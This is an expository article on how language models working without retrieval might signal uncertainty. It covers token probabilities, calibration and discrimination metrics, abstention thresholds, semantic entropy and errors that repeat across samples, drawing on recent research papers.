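# Can a Language Model Without Retrieval Signal Its Own Uncertainty?

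## What it means for a language model to signal uncertainty

"What does PGGB stand for?" is a question that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put to three chat assistants on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The Chinese assistant DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and went on to "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are inventions. The letters do have real meanings. One is the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024), in *Building pangenome graphs*, developed for comparing many genomes at once. Another, which appears in a diagram by Kalai and colleagues,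 is the Production Guild of Great Britain. (The sentence in their methods section about web search contains a slip, but its evident sense is that none of the assistants looked the letters up.)

Almost nothing in these wrong replies distinguishes them from correct ones. ChatGPT's reply did include a hedge that the letters mean different things in different contexts, but that is a fact about the abbreviation and would apply equally to a correct expansion. An attentive reader might notice that Claude's expansion does not fit the letters, and anyone who saw all three replies together would take their disagreement as a warning. Most users see only one reply, though, and these replies lacked a signal of uncertainty, meaning a number, a phrase or an "I don't know" that tends to appear when an answer is wrong and not when it is right.

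Such answers are usually called hallucinations, though definitions differ slightly. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods stated confidently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page for general readers, defines them as "plausible but false statements", without mentioning confidence. If every falsehood counts as a hallucination, a model can hallucinate less only by knowing more or answering less. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for reserving the word for confident errors, because an error with a suitable hedge is "a hypothesis offered for consideration". Under that definition, a model that signalled its uncertainty well would not hallucinate, even if it still made mistakes.

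### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

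Developers begin by training the model on a very large collection of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text. Kalai and colleagues compare it to autocomplete and give the example of a sentence that starts "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A date would fit there, so a well-trained base model will supply one whether or not that birthday appeared in its training text.

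Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies, then usually apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of reply that human raters or automatic graders score highly. The resulting assistants differ widely in how often they abstain, or decline to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave small open models the same factual questions and the same instruction about when to abstain. Versions of OLMo 3 abstained on 48 to 70% of the questions, and versions of Tulu 3 on 5 or 6%.

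A pure language model answers from its weights and the prompt alone. A retrieval-based design first fetches passages from an outside source and adds them to the question. Many commercial assistants can run either way, depending on whether search is on. The difference matters for uncertainty because a pure model's facts are spread through its weights, mixed in with grammar and style, with no record of which document a fact came from or how many documents agreed on it. A database with no entry for PGGB returns an empty result, but a language model always computes a set of probabilities that add up to one, whatever the prompt, and some token gets picked.

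Kalai and colleagues remark that a neural network is less reliable than a database of publication titles filled from the same training data. Researchers have methods for tracing an answer to the training examples that most influenced it, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, judge these less mature than the methods for measuring confidence. A retrieval-based system leaves a passage that someone can read, but when a model works without retrieval, any warning that its answer may be wrong has to come from the model itself.

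### Four places to look

Token probabilities are the obvious candidate for a signal of uncertainty. The model produces them for every answer without being asked, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this is true of no other confidence signal a user or developer could read from its output. It would be useful to know, for example, if the model gave "Polynomial" a probability of 4% and spread the rest over hundreds of other words.

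A model can also signal uncertainty by giving different answers when asked the same question again. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, describes asking an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since the true date is in autumn. The disagreement among the answers strongly suggests that the model was uncertain, though no single answer shows this.

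A developer can also examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces while processing a question. These may contain information, absent from the text, about whether the answer will be correct. Finally, the model can express uncertainty in words by giving a percentage, saying "I think" or "I'm not sure", or refusing to answer.

These sources differ in who can use them. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) separates black-box methods, which need only the ability to send prompts and read replies, from white-box methods, which need token scores, activations or the weights. Anyone can repeat a question or ask the model how confident it is, but only people who have the model itself can read its activations. The person reading a reply normally sees only the words. One signal cannot substitute for another, since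 a model may have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy stated percentages, or the reverse.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence, whatever its origin, is a number offered as the probability that an answer is correct. It can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct, just as it should rain on about three in ten of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

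A model can be well calibrated without discrimination, meaning that its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and states 60% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reader find the 40 wrong answers. Yona and colleagues make this point with a constant score of this kind. Suppose a second model also gets 60 right, but states 90% on fifty answers, 45 of them correct, and 30% on the other fifty, 15 of them correct. It is also perfectly calibrated, and a reader can use its scores to see which answers are more likely to be wrong.

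The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. Both imaginary models have an error of zero, so the measure doesn't distinguish the useless model from the useful one. It also reveals little about hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always attaches 0% confidence to its answers has no calibration error if they are all wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right.

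The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, when one correct and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model that states 60% on everything scores 0.5 because every draw is a tie. The 90-and-30 model has 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible draws, of which 1,575 win, 750 tie and 75 lose, so its AUROC is 0.81.

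Conversely, a model can separate right from wrong answers well but be badly calibrated. If the 90-and-30 model's confidences were all halved, to 45% and 15%, the order of its answers would not change and AUROC would stay at 0.81, but the calibration error would be 30 percentage points. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports something similar in real models, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but was far from their actual accuracy.

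Bad calibration is much easier to repair than bad discrimination. Anyone with a set of questions whose answers are known can learn a correction and apply it to the model's scores without changing the model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a single adjustable number. After the correction, its calibration error was 0.046 and its AUROC was 0.90. This kind of rescaling can't improve discrimination because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

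Discrimination is also where models fall short. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC for realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. A different distribution of confidence scores would shift these simulated figures somewhat, but the loss is hard to dismiss.

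Developers rarely publish either number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included calibration.

### When answering pays

How confident should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a mistake costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, let abstention earn 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

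p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, which means p > L − pL, or p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of 1 point lowers that threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, so the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Moon credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

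When L is 3, the threshold is 75%. The imaginary model that states 60% on everything therefore always abstains and scores 0. (Answering everything would have been worse, gaining 60 points and losing 120.) The 90-and-30 model answers the fifty questions on which it states 90%, gains 45 points, loses 15 and finishes on 30. Its halved version ranks the answers just as well but never reaches 75%, so it also always abstains and scores 0. The rule works only if the model already has the discrimination to find its good answers and the calibration to place them above the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes that an equivalent rule gives an incentive but does not ensure that the model has a true estimate of its chances.

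### Two tests for a signal

A candidate signal may track whether the model's answers are correct, and the model may act on the signal by abstaining or hedging when it is low. Either can be true without the other, so experiments have to check them separately.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a wrong answer and raised it from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but abstention rates barely changed. Scores rose when the researchers enforced the threshold externally, using each model's stated confidence. They interpreted this as a failure to act on useful information. That seems right but incomplete, because the stated confidence was also poorly calibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, calibration errors ran from 0.47 to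 0.85 at penalties of 10 and above. Even with the threshold enforced, no model scored above zero there, which is what a model would score by refusing every question.

A high abstention rate is little evidence by itself that a model is signaling uncertainty. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold.

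There is fairly strong evidence on the other side. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then asked the same questions with that option added. The earlier confidence predicted the later abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question did. They also altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Pushing the activations towards a low-confidence pattern made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing them the other way cut this to 7%. However, the researchers built the pattern by contrasting confidence in an answer with confidence in abstaining, so it may reflect readiness to answer as well as confidence.

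Even when a model acts on an internal signal, doing so can improve its accuracy only modestly. In that experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) breaks down a similar result on 2,000 questions. GPT-4o declined to answer 85% of the questions it had earlier got wrong, but also 65% of those it had got right.

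## What a token's probability measures

A language model computes token probabilities whenever it generates an answer, so it makes sense to examine them before any signal that requires extra questions or access to the inside of the network. However, they may not measure how likely the answer is to be right.

### From scores to the probability of an answer

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results:

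p(i) = exp(f(i)) / [exp(f(1)) + exp(f(2)) + …],

where f(i) is the logit of token i. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave these percentages unchanged. A token's probability depends only on how its score compares with the others, so a token can get a high probability simply because everything else scored lower.

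The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives "15" a 20% probability as the start of a birthday, and "June" a 10% probability after "15", then "15 June" has a probability of 2%. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) calls this product the sequence likelihood and distinguishes it from confidence. The product does not measure whether the answer is correct. Anyone who wants to use token probabilities as confidence has to decide which tokens to count and how to combine them.

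### One answer, many wordings

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of one exact string, but most answers can be worded in several ways. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an imaginary clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt yields probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the two phrases, and a reworded prompt with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the shared meaning has a probability of 0.60 both times. Anyone who took the top phrase's probability as confidence would read 45% in the first case and 40% in the second. Adding the probabilities of all the wordings fixes this if someone can list them. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning estimates the total without a list.

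Translation is an extreme case, because nearly every sentence has several good versions. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used token probabilities from two open models to flag mistakes that human annotators had marked in the models' translations. It scored the flags by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method catches most errors with few false alarms. Token probability averaged 0.12, against 0.04 to 0.06 for random flagging. Competition between valid wordings probably explains only part of this low score, since asking the models to state their confidence did little better, at 0.10 to 0.17.

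A high probability can also reflect a habit of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested the assistant version of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, on school maths problems. The most likely opening token had an average probability of 0.995, and the twentieth most likely had about 3 in 10 million. But when the researchers forced replies to begin with lower-ranked tokens, the final answers were correct about as often. In the base version, the probabilities were less lopsided, and replies that began with less likely tokens were correct less often.

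### Length, and the token that carries the fact

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer scores lower than a short one even when every token in both has the same probability. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and a hundred give 0.006. A correct answer written as a full sentence can therefore score far below the same answer given in one word.

The usual way to correct for answer length is to use length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the nth root of their product for an answer of n tokens). An answer whose tokens each have probability 0.95 then scores 0.95, whether it has twenty tokens or a hundred. Some researchers use the ordinary average instead. Either average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. For example, if a twenty-token sentence states someone's year of birth, the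 model might assign 0.10 to the year, counted here as one token, and 0.99 to each of the other tokens. The geometric mean would still be about 0.88, and the ordinary average about 0.95.

| Score | 20 tokens at 0.95 | 19 tokens at 0.99, the year at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary average | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.95 | 0.10 |

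The ordinary average is the same for both sentences, and length normalisation still gives the sentence with the doubtful year a high score of 0.88. Minimum token probability, the lowest value in the answer, identifies the year. However, in other answers the lowest value may belong to a harmless but unusual word choice.

Token entropy takes the rival tokens into account as well. It is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

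which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If the chosen token has 50% and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is 1 bit. If fifty rivals share the other half equally, it is 3.8 bits, although the chosen token's own probability is the same. Researchers either average the entropy over an answer or take its worst value.

Computer code is useful for comparing these scores because tests can show whether a program works. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) gave five OpenAI and Google models 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, a language for querying databases. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The researchers reversed the entropy scores so that higher means more confident.

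| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Average token entropy | 0.58–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.53–0.69 |
| Worst token entropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |

Scoring an answer by its most uncertain token usually works better than averaging over all its tokens. Worst token entropy, which does this, was the best token-based score in 12 of the 15 pairings of model and programming language, but its results on Java and SQL are poor. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's rigid syntax makes most tokens nearly certain whether or not the query is right, though they did not test this.

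Their figures show that a score can be well calibrated on average and still barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On Python, the length-normalised probability of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of only 0.015, but its AUROC was 0.58. The model got 91% of the problems right, and the score seems to have stayed around 90% or above whether the program was right or wrong. On SQL, where the model got 45% right, the calibration error was 0.52.

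Ma and colleagues found much the same on maths problems. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on GSMHard, which puts larger numbers into problems of the same kind. Accuracy fell from 78% on GSM8K to 26% on GSMHard, while the calibration error of the average token probability over the whole reply rose from 0.12 to 0.64. If the model was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, its average score is accuracy plus calibration error, so the score barely changed, from about 0.90 to 0.89. Larger numbers make the sums harder but leave the surrounding sentences just as predictable.

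Recalibration helps, but a correction does not always carry over to new questions or models. Ma and colleagues learned corrections for the average probability of the final answer's tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. A correction learned on GSM8K lowered the error on GSMHard by 0.21, while one learned on GSMHard raised the error on GSM8K by 0.19. A correction learned from a Qwen model raised Llama's error on GSM8K by 0.46. A developer who recalibrates token probabilities therefore needs the same model's answers to test questions about as difficult as those users will ask.

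### After a chain of thought

The probability of the final answer alone is a poor measure of uncertainty when the model has written out its reasoning first, because it measures how well the answer agrees with the preceding text, including any mistakes. For example, once a chain of thought contains the error "6 × 7 = 48", "48" is almost certain to follow "so the answer is".

The effect was nearly total in two Qwen3 models that Ma and colleagues tested. One got 81.0% of the GSMHard problems right, and its answer tokens had a calibration error of 0.190. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, it got 97.2% right with an error of 0.028. In both cases the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, as happens when a model gives practically every answer a probability of 100%.

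*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested the mechanism on models that answer questions about pictures. It scored how well an answer's probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than chance. On 3,900 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.498 when it answered directly and 0.141 when it reasoned first. The researchers then replaced every mention of the eventual answer in the reasoning with a blank and recomputed the answer's probability. The score rose to 0.475. Blanking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210, so most of the drop came from the answer already being in the text. The comparison was less clear on a set of visual maths problems, because blanking random tokens greatly lowered the score there.

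Token entropy can become a worse guide to correctness even as a model becomes more accurate. On those visual maths problems, a version of the model trained to reason got 80% right, compared with 64% for the ordinary version answering directly. But the ranking score for average token entropy fell from 0.413 in the ordinary version to −0.056 in the reasoning version, slightly worse than chance.

The reasoning may carry more information than the final tokens. Ma and colleagues found that the average probability over the whole reply was better calibrated than the answer tokens in all 15 pairings of model and problem set. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harder competition problems. Scores based on the full reply had an average AUROC of about 0.73, but their average calibration errors ran from 33 to 42 percentage points. Those errors probably overstate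 the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers scored repeated subsamples of the answers, and the figures suggest that these held about as many wrong answers as right ones. For example, Qwen2.5 7B got 76% of one problem set right, so even 100% confidence in every answer would have produced an error of only 24 points, yet the reported errors for its full-reply scores reached 45.

More surprisingly, calibration generally improved when Li and colleagues replaced the token probabilities in an earlier method with a constant. That method picks out the reasoning tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. The constant was the same for every answer a model gave on a problem set, so the score depended only on how many tokens the method picked. The individual probabilities therefore had not been responsible for the good calibration.

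Li and colleagues then built a confidence score by running a second, smaller model over the same reasoning and counting the places where the two models' next-token probabilities differed sharply. Confidence is 95% with no such places and falls linearly to 5% at ten. This cut the average calibration error to 13.0 points, with an AUROC of 0.75. Adding the average token probability to the score improved ranking, raising the AUROC to 0.81, but left the calibration error almost unchanged. The method needs a second model, so it goes beyond what a single model can signal about itself.

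Some of the apparent information in reasoning tokens may only reflect length, because models tend to write more when they are struggling. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested a popular method that averages token confidence over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest average. A small open reasoning model wrote 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems, and Mallappa compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. On the harder set, the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.585, while ranking the chains from shortest to longest gave 0.715. On the easier set, the two were about equal. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.49 and 0.52, roughly chance level.

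Part of the explanation is statistical, because token confidence drifts slowly up and down and a longer chain has more chances to drift low. Within single chains on the harder set, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the same confidence values to remove the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15. Her experiment covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 127 of the problems had both right and wrong chains to compare. The result is still a good reason to compare any confidence score for reasoning with chain length alone.

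### Is it confidence in a claim?

Better formulas can deal with some of these failures. A more basic objection would remain even if every answer had one wording, one length and no reasoning before it:

1. A token probability, or any combination of token probabilities, is about a piece of text given the text before it.
2. Training fits these probabilities to how often such text occurs.
3. How often people write a claim is not how likely the claim is to be true.
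4. Therefore the probability a model gives to an answer is not its confidence that the answer is true.

Suppose that, in the training text, 80% of the sentences that begin "Humans use only" continue with "ten percent of their brains". A base model that had learned this pattern perfectly would give that continuation a probability of 80%. This would be exactly right as a prediction of the text but badly wrong as confidence in the claim, which is a popular misconception. Further training on the same text would not lower the probability.

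The weak step is from 3 to 4. Frequency and truth are different things, but they can still go together, and how closely they do depends on the prompt. Suppose the prompt is instead a quiz question asking whether humans use only ten percent of their brains, with the options A for yes and B for no, followed by "Correct answer:". Text like that usually continues with an answer key, and answer keys are mostly right. To predict them well, a model has to give high probability to the letters that tend to be correct and spread its probability when it can't tell. In this setting, fitting the text and being calibrated about the answers come to nearly the same thing. (Why base models achieve this, and what post-training does to it, is a subject of its own. Premise 2 really describes only base models.)

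The argument therefore shows that nobody should assume a token's probability is confidence in a claim, but it doesn't rule out that the two can match.

### When one token is the whole answer

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the failures described so far. If the model must reply with a single letter and no reasoning, each answer has one wording and one length, and there is nothing to average. Kumaran and colleagues used questions like these to get the GPT-4o scores they successfully corrected.

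Small models vary much more. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. Without correction, the calibration error of the answer letter's probability was 0.085 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.125 for Mistral 7B and 0.497 for Gemma 3 4B. Llama got only 23% of the questions right, so a model can be fairly well calibrated while knowing little. All five models were worse calibrated when they stated their confidence as a number, with errors from 0.61 to 0.78. But on four easier tests, neither the letter's probability nor the stated number was consistently better.

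These figures also depend on how researchers handle the share of probability that always goes to tokens other than the answer letters. They can leave it out and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to one, or keep the raw values. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice alone shifted the calibration error by 0.149 on average, more than Llama's entire error.

The token also has to be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives two examples where the first token is not. If a reply opens with "I believe the answer is A", the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position mean little. In a reply that opens with "A possible answer could be C", the first token looks like a choice of A, although the reply suggests C.

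Rescaling, a standard step, can hide this mismatch completely. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, rescales by applying softmax to only the tokens for the numbers 0 to 100. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the permitted answers had almost no probability to rescale. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. One model gave the letter A a probability of practically 1, because it was about to answer the quoted question before making its forecast. The five numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion. A scoring program would have rescaled their probabilities to total 100% and returned a normal-looking forecast.

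Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts obtained this way had an AUROC of 0.49. When Guo and colleagues began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and left the model to supply the number, the AUROC rose to 0.62. They recommend checking how much probability the permitted answers have before rescaling. A tiny amount is a warning but doesn't prove the score is useless. In another test, they asked models whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, but comparing the two still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

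### Certain of the token, wrong about the odds

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests for random outcomes, such as a coin flip or a die roll, five times in a plain version and five times with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". For the coin flip, both models always answered "heads" with a probability of at least 0.998, although the correct probability is 0.5. For the die roll, both always answered "4", for which the correct probability is 0.17. GPT-4.1 gave that token a probability of 0.96 in the plain version and 0.92 when the die was described as fair. Adding "fair" raised DeepSeek's probability from 0.30 to 0.59, further from the correct value.

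Yet both models could explain the correct odds in words, and all their replies were acceptable, since "4" is a possible roll. The token probabilities are wrong only if someone reads them as the odds of the event. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities may closely approximate how often each token would appear if someone repeated the same query many times. On that reading, 0.999 for "heads" is an accurate estimate of how often GPT-4.1 would write "heads".

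*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the probabilities directly when models had to pick a number from a range. The probabilities already favoured certain numbers before any token was drawn, so the program that draws the tokens is not the source of the preference. A common sampling setting that discards unlikely tokens added little to it. The study also found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, sharpens these preferences.

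Low token probabilities can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that an answer is likely to be wrong when it isn't. When asked to pick a Shakespeare play uniformly at random, GPT-4.1 gave its chosen title an average probability of only 0.20, but any of the plays would have been acceptable. The probability alone is not enough to distinguish ignorance from a free choice among acceptable answers.

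### Who can read the numbers

Anyone who runs an open model can read every token probability, but many companies that offer models over the internet release few or none. Toney-Wails and Wails could get only the 20 most likely tokens at each position from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Such a list usually includes the chosen token's probability, but entropy calculated from it is likely to be slightly too low. The lists also leave out the probabilities of most other complete answers, because they cover only positions along the reply the model wrote. Someone who wants to know whether the model might have given a different answer has to ask it again.

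## Agreement among repeated answers

When a model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, the disagreement was a sign of uncertainty. Turning that kind of disagreement into a score requires deciding which answers count as the same and how to measure the spread.

### From ten answers to one number

A program sends the question several times, say ten, each time in a fresh conversation and with the model sampling its tokens at random. A judge, usually another language model, then groups answers that mean the same thing. The usual test is entailment in both directions, which means that each answer must imply the other, given the question. "15 June" and "He was born on June 15th" pass this test. Finally, the program measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

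The best-known measure is semantic entropy. If p(c) is the share of the answers in group c, then

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose ten sampled birthdays fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The four terms are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to a semantic entropy of 1.28 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) The entropy is 0.33 nats if nine of the ten answers agree, 0 if all ten agree, and 2.30 if all ten are different.

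A simpler score, semantic confidence, is the share of answers in the largest group. It is 40% in the first case and 90% in the second. Base models are provably calibrated on this measure under certain conditions.

Counting answers gives only a rough estimate of the entropy, because it treats the observed shares as if they were the true probabilities. *SENECA* (2026), which develops estimators for small samples, identifies this method with the "plug-in" estimator. A model that chose evenly among 50 birthdays would have an entropy of 3.91 nats, but the estimate from ten samples can be at most 2.30. If token probabilities are available, a program can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting them.

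### How well it works

The method became prominent through *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Three of the paper's four authors had introduced semantic entropy at a conference the year before. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that can change with something as irrelevant as the random seed. For example, when they asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

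The researchers tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google queries and school maths. For each question, the model wrote one answer with little randomness, which the researchers marked right or wrong, and ten more with greater randomness. GPT-3.5 grouped the ten answers by meaning, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy from the groups. Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. The grouping needs no labelled examples.

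The researchers regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations, because the test also counted errors that a model makes every time. That is fair, but 0.79 is still the relevant figure for a user who wants to know whether an answer is wrong, whatever the reason.

Long replies need an extra step because ten biographies of the same person will mention different facts, even if the model is sure of all of them. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of the answers, averaged over a claim's questions, identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

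SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is a related method that works sentence by sentence. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that SelfCheckGPT samples several replies and measures how much they contradict the sentences being checked, on the assumption that a model is more consistent about what it knows. SelfCheckGPT doesn't sort the replies into groups.

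How well semantic entropy works on newer models depends heavily on the questions asked. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested it with small open models on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. The table shows its AUROC.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
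| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

For Llama, a score based on the probability of a single answer reached 0.66, 0.66 and 0.69 on the same three sets. Repeated sampling therefore helped a lot on trivia but did not help on the medical questions.

Results can be much worse than this. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested the average similarity between a model's answers, a measure closely related to semantic entropy, on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The AUROC was 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for its own approximation of SelfCheckGPT, though it used its own benchmark and included both as baselines for a rival method.

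Two broad comparisons from June 2026 found no method that was best overall. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Methods that combined several signals did well under most conditions. One of these, BSDetector, bases 70% of its score on agreement among answers and 30% on the model's reply when asked whether its answer is correct. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that their effectiveness varied with the task and the model.

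### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If someone was born on 2 October and all ten answers are "15 June", the semantic entropy is zero and the semantic confidence is 100%, the same as if the model knew the date.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all meant the same as the original answer. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when all of them were self-consistent. The low scores almost follow from the definition, since an answer whose samples all agree can hardly have higher entropy than a correct one.

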